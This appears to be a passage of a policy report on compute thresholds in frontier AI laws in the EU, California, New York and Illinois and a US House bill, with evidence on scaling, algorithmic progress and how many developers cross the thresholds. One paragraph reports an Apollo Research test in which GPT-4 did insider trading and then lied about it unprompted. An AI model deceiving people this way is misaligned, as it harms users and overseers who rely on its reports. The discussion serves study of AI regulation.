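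The law already allows for the possibility that its premise about release is wrong. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's own storage and use of a model, and the regular summaries give the state some information about what happens before the public has access. Smaller developers don't have to submit these summaries, but they do report internal accidents after they happen.

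California also encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models that aren't frontier models. These voluntary reports can provide information about dangerous models below the general threshold. Executive Order 14110 had no source of such information.

### New York: two deleted clauses

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) take effect on 1 January 2027 and use California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

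According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill required a model to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute. The New York State Senate's print of that bill extended the definition to models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. The amended Act contains neither the cost requirement nor the distillation clause.

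The cost floor would have exempted a developer who managed a training run of 10^26 operations for $90 million. Keeping it would have meant assuming that models that are cheap to train are safe. Without it, the law continues to apply as computing gets cheaper, although the strictest duties still apply only to developers with $500 million in revenue.

Removing the distillation clause, by contrast, made New York's law rely more heavily on compute than the bill that legislators first passed. The clause hedged against the failure of the compute premise, because a distilled model can pick up abilities from a larger model without repeating its training. Under the amended definition, a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

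Hochul complained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which quotes her memo, describes the amendments as meeting this concern by aligning the Act with California's. Making rules clear and uniform is a good reason to rewrite a definition, but it has no bearing on whether distilled models are dangerous, and the amendments removed the hedge without any finding that the risk had gone away.

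The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The unstated premise is that such research won't produce a frontier model that needs supervision. That premise would be false if a university trained such a model or lost control of one.

### Illinois: audits

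Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no findings between its title and its definitions, so a reader has to infer every premise from how its rules operate.

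Illinois adds an annual outside audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The audit depends heavily on the premise that tests reveal capability, because both the framework and the assessments it describes are the developer's own. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had run every test it promised even if the model had an ability that none of the tests measured.

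### The federal draft

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They then split it up (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Its frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stronger state laws in force, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

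The July bill keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but changes the financial criteria. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the June draft excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. Under the July bill, compute alone makes a company a frontier developer. To count as large, a frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. To count as very large, it must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

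California's law and the House bill therefore differ on which frontier developers count as large. A developer that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years is large under the House bill but not in California. If it earned $600 million a year and had spent less than $1 billion over the three years, it would be large in California but not under the House bill. The House test covers more of the companies that rely on investment, though not all of them, because it requires revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would have to file only the basic reports.

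The bill states the purpose of a threshold more clearly than the state laws do. A threshold should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. But the official in charge could only raise the thresholds, not lower them, so the bill relies on dangerous models continuing to need more than 10^26 operations to train. That is hard to reconcile with its instruction to take algorithmic progress into account, since better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.

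Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as ones that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This test works only if someone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, the kind of estimate Leveson distrusts. The sponsors did plan for one way this could fail, by having the government revoke an organisation's licence if technological change made its methods obsolete.

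The bill would also improve on California's warning sign for closed weights by making any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt.

### The premises side by side

The first column below applies the procedure to all five texts. "FRONTIER" is the July bill, which is not law.

| Premise | Where the rule depends on it | Stated? | What would contradict it | Allowance for failure |
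|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises with training compute | EU Article 51; the 10^26 definitions | In EU Recital 111; silent in California's findings and in Illinois | A model far below the line matches those above it at dangerous tasks | The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 |
| Deployment settles what a model can do | The way each text counts compute | Silent | A released model becomes dangerous through longer running times or new tools | Annex XIII criteria on autonomy and tools |
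| Few developers reach the frontier | SB 53; FRONTIER | By Franklin; implied in SB 53, finding (k) | Small companies train models above the line, or soon match the leaders | SB 53, finding (n), foresees more legislation |
| Danger stays at the frontier | EU Article 3(64); SB 53 | Silent in the EU; provisional in California | A model that others have overtaken gives expert help with a weapon | The fixed EU line keeps older large models in the tier |
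| Weights stay closed | EU provider duties; the states' definitions of a developer | Silent | A developer publishes a covered model's weights, or a thief copies them | Duties to secure weights; theft reports in FRONTIER |
| Revenue marks the firms that matter | The $500 million line; FRONTIER's tiers | Partly, as "well-resourced" in SB 53 | A company below the line trains a leading model | Basic reports from every frontier developer |
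| Danger begins at release | Reports due at deployment | Silent | A model causes serious harm while only its developer is using it | Regular summaries of internal risk from large developers |
| Tests reveal capability | EU Article 51; safety frameworks; Illinois' audits | Partly, with doubts, in Recital 111 | A model turns out to have a dangerous ability that its tests missed | EU designation after release; loss of a verifier's licence in FRONTIER |

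### Thresholds as compromises

Lawmakers may have chosen the 10^26 threshold because they needed a line, that one was available and the companies would accept it, without necessarily believing that danger starts there. Some evidence supports this account. Rebecca Kern, a correspondent at the news service The Capitol Forum, said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, Broadband Breakfast reports. And when California reviews its definitions, officials must aim for ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. A threshold could meet all of these criteria without marking the point where danger starts.

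Whether a rule works doesn't depend on what legislators believed when they wrote it, though the objection is probably right about what many of them believed. A motorway speed limit of 70 mph is also a compromise. Nobody thinks driving becomes dangerous at 71, but the limit would be pointless if crashes had nothing to do with speed. Similarly, the 10^26 compute threshold could be wrong by a factor of several and still direct attention to roughly the right companies. But if models trained with a thousandth of that compute became as dangerous as those above the threshold, the compromise would no longer protect people from them, even if everyone who agreed to it was still satisfied.

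A compute threshold is also convenient only under certain conditions. To know in advance whether the law will apply, a developer needs to predict how much compute it will use, including for any later fine-tuning. Outsiders need reliable compute figures to check whether the law applies, and developers often publish none.

The objection does change which purpose a rule should be tested against. If New York adopted California's definition partly so that companies would face one rule, that aim succeeds as long as the two states keep the same number, whatever researchers discover about compute and danger. A list of premises should therefore record the purpose behind each one. A legislator who voted for 10^26 to get a uniform law can judge it by reading other states' statutes, but one who voted for it to catch dangerous models needs evidence about the models.

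## Evidence from measurement: does risk track training compute?

A compute threshold can protect people only if training compute predicts how capable a model is and capability predicts how much harm it could do. Researchers have measured how compute relates to capability many times, but they know far less about how capability relates to risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler break the link between training compute and risk into three correlations. Compute correlates with a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss correlates with capability, and capability with risk. Although Heim and Koessler are among the main defenders of using training compute as a proxy for risk, they call it "a very crude proxy for risk" because each correlation is imperfect.

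### Estimating the compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters (another name for its weights). Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

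training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

The formula leaves out the computation that transformers, the design behind most current language models, use to compare each token with the ones before it. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put this extra computation per token at about three times the product of the number of layers, the width of the comparison step and the length of the text sequence. With Llama's published dimensions (126 layers, a width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens), this adds about 2% to the formula's result.

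The larger errors come from secrecy. If an outsider knows a closed model's parameters and training tokens only to within a factor of two each, their product, and so the compute estimate, could be wrong by a factor of four. If the estimate were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25, and the outsider could not tell whether the model was above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

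The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process each token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them per token takes about as much compute per token as training a dense model with 50 billion parameters.

Analysts can also estimate compute from hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over five weeks to reach 10^25. Real chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so analysts have to guess how much. If the chips ran at 45% of their rated speed but an analyst assumes 30%, the estimate will be a third too low.

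Heim and Koessler think the exact method isn't critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for deciding which companies a regulator should contact, but less so for checking whether a threshold still works, since a fourfold error can hide a year or more of technical progress.

### When more compute means more capability

If developers keep their methods the same, more compute reliably produces a better model. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. A common one is:

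loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of training runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that OpenAI fitted such a curve to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

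Capability is less predictable than loss. The smaller models that OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored. If only an exactly correct answer earns a point, a model can improve steadily long before its score rises. That may be true, but exact correctness often matters. For example, code written to break into a system either works or doesn't. A regulator who knew a model's loss still couldn't tell when a dangerous ability would appear.

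The broadest evidence comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, to give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when the two numbers are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting has 2.65.

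Ho and colleagues then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in capability. They expected capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and fitted the slope for each generation. On average, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

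### Better methods move the line

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce, over time, the compute needed for a fixed capability. Estimates of how fast it rises differ widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between fivefold and slightly less than twofold.

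The 2025 paper arrives at a higher figure by a different route. Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the slope from the Llama models and b measures the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k is 0.168, so a year of better methods is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

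The estimate of six is very uncertain, with a range from one (no improvement) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama generations imply a fall of four or five times a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, they got nine times a year, with a range from three to 40.

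A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, has estimated that the compute needed to match the capability of an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is called catch-up progress, and a higher figure is plausible for it because followers can copy what the leader did.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that first needed 10^25 FLOP.

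| Estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed after three years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best methods | 9 times | 1.4 × 10^22 | 13 months |
| MIRI researcher, low figure | 16 times | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |
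| MIRI researcher, high figure | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it would mean that one A100 chip could do in under two days what had taken thousands of them weeks three years earlier. The fastest rates may be accurate for a short period but still useless for projecting several years ahead.

There is also direct evidence that savings don't carry over to small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested past innovations at different scales. Together, they made training only about eight times more efficient at the performance level a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. The gains were much larger at the scale of 2023's leading models. So a method that saves a large developer a lot of compute may do little for someone with a few chips, and the lower figures in the table are probably too low.

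Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of test. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) re-examined an earlier estimate for programs that classify images and found that it could vary by about a factor of ten depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Extra compute soon brings old programs up to an easy target, so better methods appear to contribute little, whereas with a hard target they appear to contribute almost everything. A legislature worried about a specific danger would need the rate of progress for that danger, but these studies measure general performance.

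Even at the slowest estimate in the table, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, models with a tenth of the original compute catch up in about two years, which is fast by the standards of legislation. Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gained by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of design, from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one step at a time) to transformers. Heim and Koessler expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, but if the next big saving also comes from a single new design, a threshold could look sound for years and then fail before the next scheduled review.

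One candidate is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that bases its output on only some of the preceding tokens. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, reports that Griffin performed about as well as comparable transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the formula above, a Griffin model would then need less than a sixth of the compute used to train a transformer of the same size.

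### Capability from other sources

Developers can also raise a model's capability in ways that the training formula barely registers, or misses completely.

A user can increase inference-time compute by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, with no change in the model's training compute.

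Generating many attempts helps only if someone can recognise the successful one. A hacker can run a piece of code and see whether it breaks into a test system, but a would-be bioweapon maker who receives 50 protocols has no easy way to find the one that works. Extra inference should therefore weaken a training-compute threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although the studies here don't test that.

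The effect is older than language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played far better when it could search through possible moves than when it used its neural network alone. Early language models gained less from extra attempts because their answers were too poor for repetition to help much. Better training made extra inference worthwhile, so the two kinds of compute partly depend on each other.

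*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds two more routes. Developers can put a model inside software that gives it tools and a memory, and they can compress a capable model until it runs on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is now "empirically false at the frontier". He is right about what determines capability, but a threshold only requires the two to be correlated, and he still considers thresholds useful for a first screening.

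Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks, usually after pre-training. The EU's compute count includes it but not inference. Heim and Koessler cite research in which changes made after pre-training improved models as much as increasing training compute five to 20 times would have. Yet fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to a model's compute, and at most about 14% among the language models they knew of in 2024. Adding the compute from pre-training and later training together therefore gives a total that doesn't reflect how much each contributed to capability.

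In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, so it can acquire strong abilities with a fraction of the teacher's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data because distillation would distort the relationship they wanted to measure. Their sixfold estimate therefore leaves out one of the main ways a model trained with little compute can become capable.

Distillation needs a capable teacher model, so it is better suited to catching up than to reaching a new level of capability first. A compute threshold can therefore still cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss the student models that acquire it later. New York's deleted distillation clause would have covered such students of frontier models.

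The clearest sign that capability may not track training compute comes from OpenAI's models. Epoch AI finds that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting is 0.56 higher. At the average Llama slope, a gain of that size from compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 used. The separate slopes for the three Llama generations give multiples from 16 to about 100.

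Some of the difference comes from the high-effort setting, which uses more compute at inference. The index also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where thinking for longer helps most. Still, even o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scores 2.16 in its own high-effort setting, which is higher than GPT-4.5's score. These benchmark results count against Heim and Koessler's prediction that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let models skip several generations of scaling.

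### From capability to risk

There is much less evidence on danger. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute was highly uncertain. Harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether defenders benefit from AI more than attackers do, and how well a society copes with an emergency. Greater capability can even reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell whether this benefit outweighs the harm from people relying more heavily on such models.

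Specialised models can be dangerous without much training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. When researchers made it seek toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. A predicted molecule is still far from a weapon, since someone has to make it and deliver it.

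Biology looks similar. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's AI chips. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more for them. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but California adopted only the general threshold.

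These cases don't refute the premise behind the frontier laws, which concern general-purpose models. For those models, the record up to 2024 gives the premise some support. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP and judges that the smaller general-purpose ones had not yet posed extreme risks. But this shows only that no disaster had happened, not what the models could have done for a determined attacker. Better methods have also appeared since 2024.

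GPT-4, whose training compute was about a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations, has shown troubling behaviour. In a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, it carried out insider trading and then lied about it, although nobody had told it to do either. The test showed that GPT-4 would deceive, but not that it could cause a catastrophe, so it supports the EU's lower threshold more than it discredits the American one.

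Even a perfect measure of general capability would miss some of the risk. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Hacking depends heavily on coding, so two models with the same training compute and overall capability could differ a lot in how much they help an attacker.

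The European Commission has given a more modest reason for its threshold. As quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it used training compute because the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP "are not yet well enough understood". A regulator can defend this reason without knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous. But once researchers have studied many models at that scale and understand them better, the Commission would need to either raise the threshold or justify it differently.

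### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. They argue that a regulator needs a starting point, and that the alternatives are harder to use when the decision is needed.

Before training begins, a developer can calculate training compute from the model size and data it has to choose anyway, but it cannot calculate capability. If the law requires strong protection for the weights during training, the developer must know in advance whether the requirement applies.

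Training compute is also comparatively hard to dispute, because two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same number if the law says which operations count. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to understate without weakening the model. A developer that cuts training compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it can deliberately lower a benchmark score without making the model much weaker.

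The last point depends on the methods staying the same. Ansari summarises four ways to produce a frontier model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and relying on extra inference. Heim and Koessler distinguish deliberate evasion from ordinary technical progress. The distinction matters when judging a company's conduct, but both affect the threshold in the same way.

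Training compute also tracks the cost of training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the final training run would cost roughly $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a chip rental price they call optimistic. A compute threshold therefore exempts most small developers, as long as computing stays expensive enough.

They mainly argue that the threshold should work as an initial filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, and that the safeguards required should then depend on the results of capability tests and risk assessments. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote, takes the same position. Other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site closely only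 if it does.

Cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies is structured this way. It requires only a notification for some deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it prohibits some deals above 10^25. The EU AI Act also lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the Act's compute threshold.

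This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. The developer of a harmless model does some paperwork and testing, and in the EU it can then ask to leave the stricter tier. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because closer tests can't catch those models if the law requires the tests only above the threshold. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to put a model below 10^25 FLOP in the stricter tier. The state laws include no equivalent power, so someone would have to notice the danger and the legislature would have to change the definition.

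Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that thresholds will change what developers build. A company might stop training just below the threshold, leaving its model more error-prone than necessary, or choose a design only because it uses fewer operations. They present this as a possibility and give no example. If it happened often, regulators' reliance on compute would make it a worse proxy for risk.

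### Which version survives

The evidence is against a strong version of the premise, in which a fixed number of training operations separates dangerous models from safe ones. Under every central estimate, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten within about two years. Inference and distillation also add capability that the count of training operations does not include.

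A weaker claim is better supported, that at a given date, general-purpose models with new and dangerous abilities are likely to be among those trained with the most compute. Scaling laws support this, as does the fact that followers can distil only what a leader has already achieved. GPT-5 shows that ranking models by compute can give the wrong order near the top, but a compute threshold can still work as a filter as long as the dangerous models are above it.

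The weaker version justifies less regulation. It supports using a compute threshold to find new dangers early, provided that someone keeps the threshold up to date, but not leaving models below it unexamined, especially after a dangerous ability has appeared in a larger model.

The following indicators, proposed here in the spirit of Leveson's method, would show the weaker version failing:

- A general-purpose model below the threshold performs as well on a test of dangerous ability as the models above it. This is the most direct sign, because it skips the uncertain step from general capability to risk.
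- The least compute that matches the first model above the threshold falls below a tenth of the threshold. Matching on general benchmarks would be an early warning, and matching on dangerous tasks would be a failure.
- The most capable model of the year is not among the ten or so with the most training compute. One close miss like GPT-5 means little, but several in a row would mean that the ranking no longer works.
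- A new design reaches the same capability with several times less compute at large scale. Smooth yearly averages would register this late, so someone has to watch for it separately.
- Developers spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning and inference. This wouldn't prove that the threshold had failed, but it would mean that the scaling laws behind it describe less of what makes a model capable.
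- Outsiders can no longer estimate the compute of leading models to within a factor of about two. The threshold might still be sound, but nobody independent could check it.

The cut-off values are judgements, and a regulator might reasonably choose others. Six outside studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 to inform the AI Act provide some of the groundwork. One covers compute thresholds and another covers identifying high-impact capabilities. The most direct indicator is the hardest to collect, because it requires tests for dangerous abilities on models whose developers have no legal duty to run such tests.

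## Evidence from counts: how many developers reach the frontier, and how fast others follow

Regulators can use a filter based on training compute to decide where to look first. Whether they can then do their job depends on how many models and companies the filter catches and how soon others reach the same level.

### Why the number matters

Article 51 of the EU AI Act would classify models correctly whether five companies built them or fifty, but the duties that follow apply to each model. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it of every systemic-risk model, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's AI Office must check compliance with these duties, so its work grows with the number of models. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff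 members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Negotiated codes also work best when only a few developers matter. In July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, and that Meta had refused. If only a dozen developers matter, a refusal stands out and the Commission can watch that company more closely, but 26 signatures would cover only a small share of two hundred.

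California's SB 53 depends on the number of developers in another way, since it can spare smaller companies only if they don't use more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

### Five answers from one table

The simplest measure is the number of models above a compute threshold. A regulator could also count the developers who have trained such a model, or ignore compute and count the developers whose best model scores within a fixed distance of the top score.

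The table below shows nine leading developers in mid-June 2026. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The last column gives the largest training run among each developer's released models for which Epoch AI has published an estimate.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Largest estimated run (FLOP) |
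|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.2 | 8.1 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
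| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 148.9 | 12.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Three of these developers have an estimated run above the American threshold of 10^26, and seven have one above the EU's 10^25. Counting by score requires choosing how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 3.5 points equals about three months. Two developers are within three months of the leader, four within six months, and all nine within a year.

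The counts also include different companies. xAI has the largest estimated training run of the nine and the lowest score. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores slightly higher than xAI's model, but its estimated compute is 3% below the EU's threshold, so the Act might not presume that it poses systemic risk. The estimate is far too rough to determine which side of the threshold the model is on.

Counts based on scores can also change when the index is revised. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.7 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. In the June table, the gap was 6.2 points because the index had rescored both models. A law that covered every developer within three months of the leader would have included Google in May and dropped it in June, although Google had not changed its model. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method again that November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

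Counting by rank avoids this problem but can't test whether the list is short. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls only the top ten models by training compute "frontier", so there are never more than ten places, however many companies catch up.

The number of companies the regulator questions isn't a reliable count of frontier developers either. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy, so a company could receive questions without having trained a model near the frontier.

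### Models above the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 more that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Twelve developers made the 33 models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them, but the list also included models from the oil company Aramco, the chipmaker Nvidia and two start-ups, Inflection and Mistral.

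Far fewer models had crossed 10^26. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The only other model on the list with an estimate that high was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI marked that estimate as speculative. The list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch AI's later index table gives 3.8 × 10^26, which is about six times higher and moves the model above the American threshold.

A count also depends on what its author treats as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs, and DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model. A regulator who counted every version on sale would get a higher number.

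To project future counts, Epoch AI first estimates the largest training run of each coming year from spending on the computing cluster, the computing power that money buys, and how long training lasts. It then assumes that the amounts of computation used to train other models will be spread out below that run roughly as they were from 2010 to 2024, adjusted for how many developers stay close to the top. Finally, it estimates how many notable models will be released and counts those above each threshold.

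The median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Two other scenarios show how uncertain this is:

- In the conservative scenario, spending stalls and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs. The count is about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030.
- In the aggressive scenario, investment booms and spreads across many developers. The count is about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

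A fixed threshold therefore catches dozens of models even if investment grows less than expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a similar method on the same database and forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the AI Office had the 160 supervisors recommended for 2030, it would have about 0.5 to 1.5 for each model. The forecast counts include old models that developers may have withdrawn, so the workload could be lighter.

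It is hard to tell whether the projections are on track. The median scenario assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. Yet in mid-2026, the largest known run listed by Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used only slightly more compute than Grok 3. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped revealing enough for Epoch AI to estimate their compute. Lack of disclosure is at least part of the explanation, since Epoch AI's June 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Muse Spark.

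The projections also count models rather than developers, so they are weaker evidence about small companies than they seem. At the 2025 ratio of 33 models to 12 developers, 30 models above 10^26 would come from about 11 developers. The number could easily be lower, because companies that can afford training runs of that size tend to do several.

In the median scenario, only 11 of 2030's models would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The number of models above 10^26 rises mainly because the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. If lawmakers raised the threshold along with the largest runs, the number of models above it could stay small, but the threshold would then exclude older models that were dangerous when they were new and are no less dangerous now.

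### How long a leader stays alone

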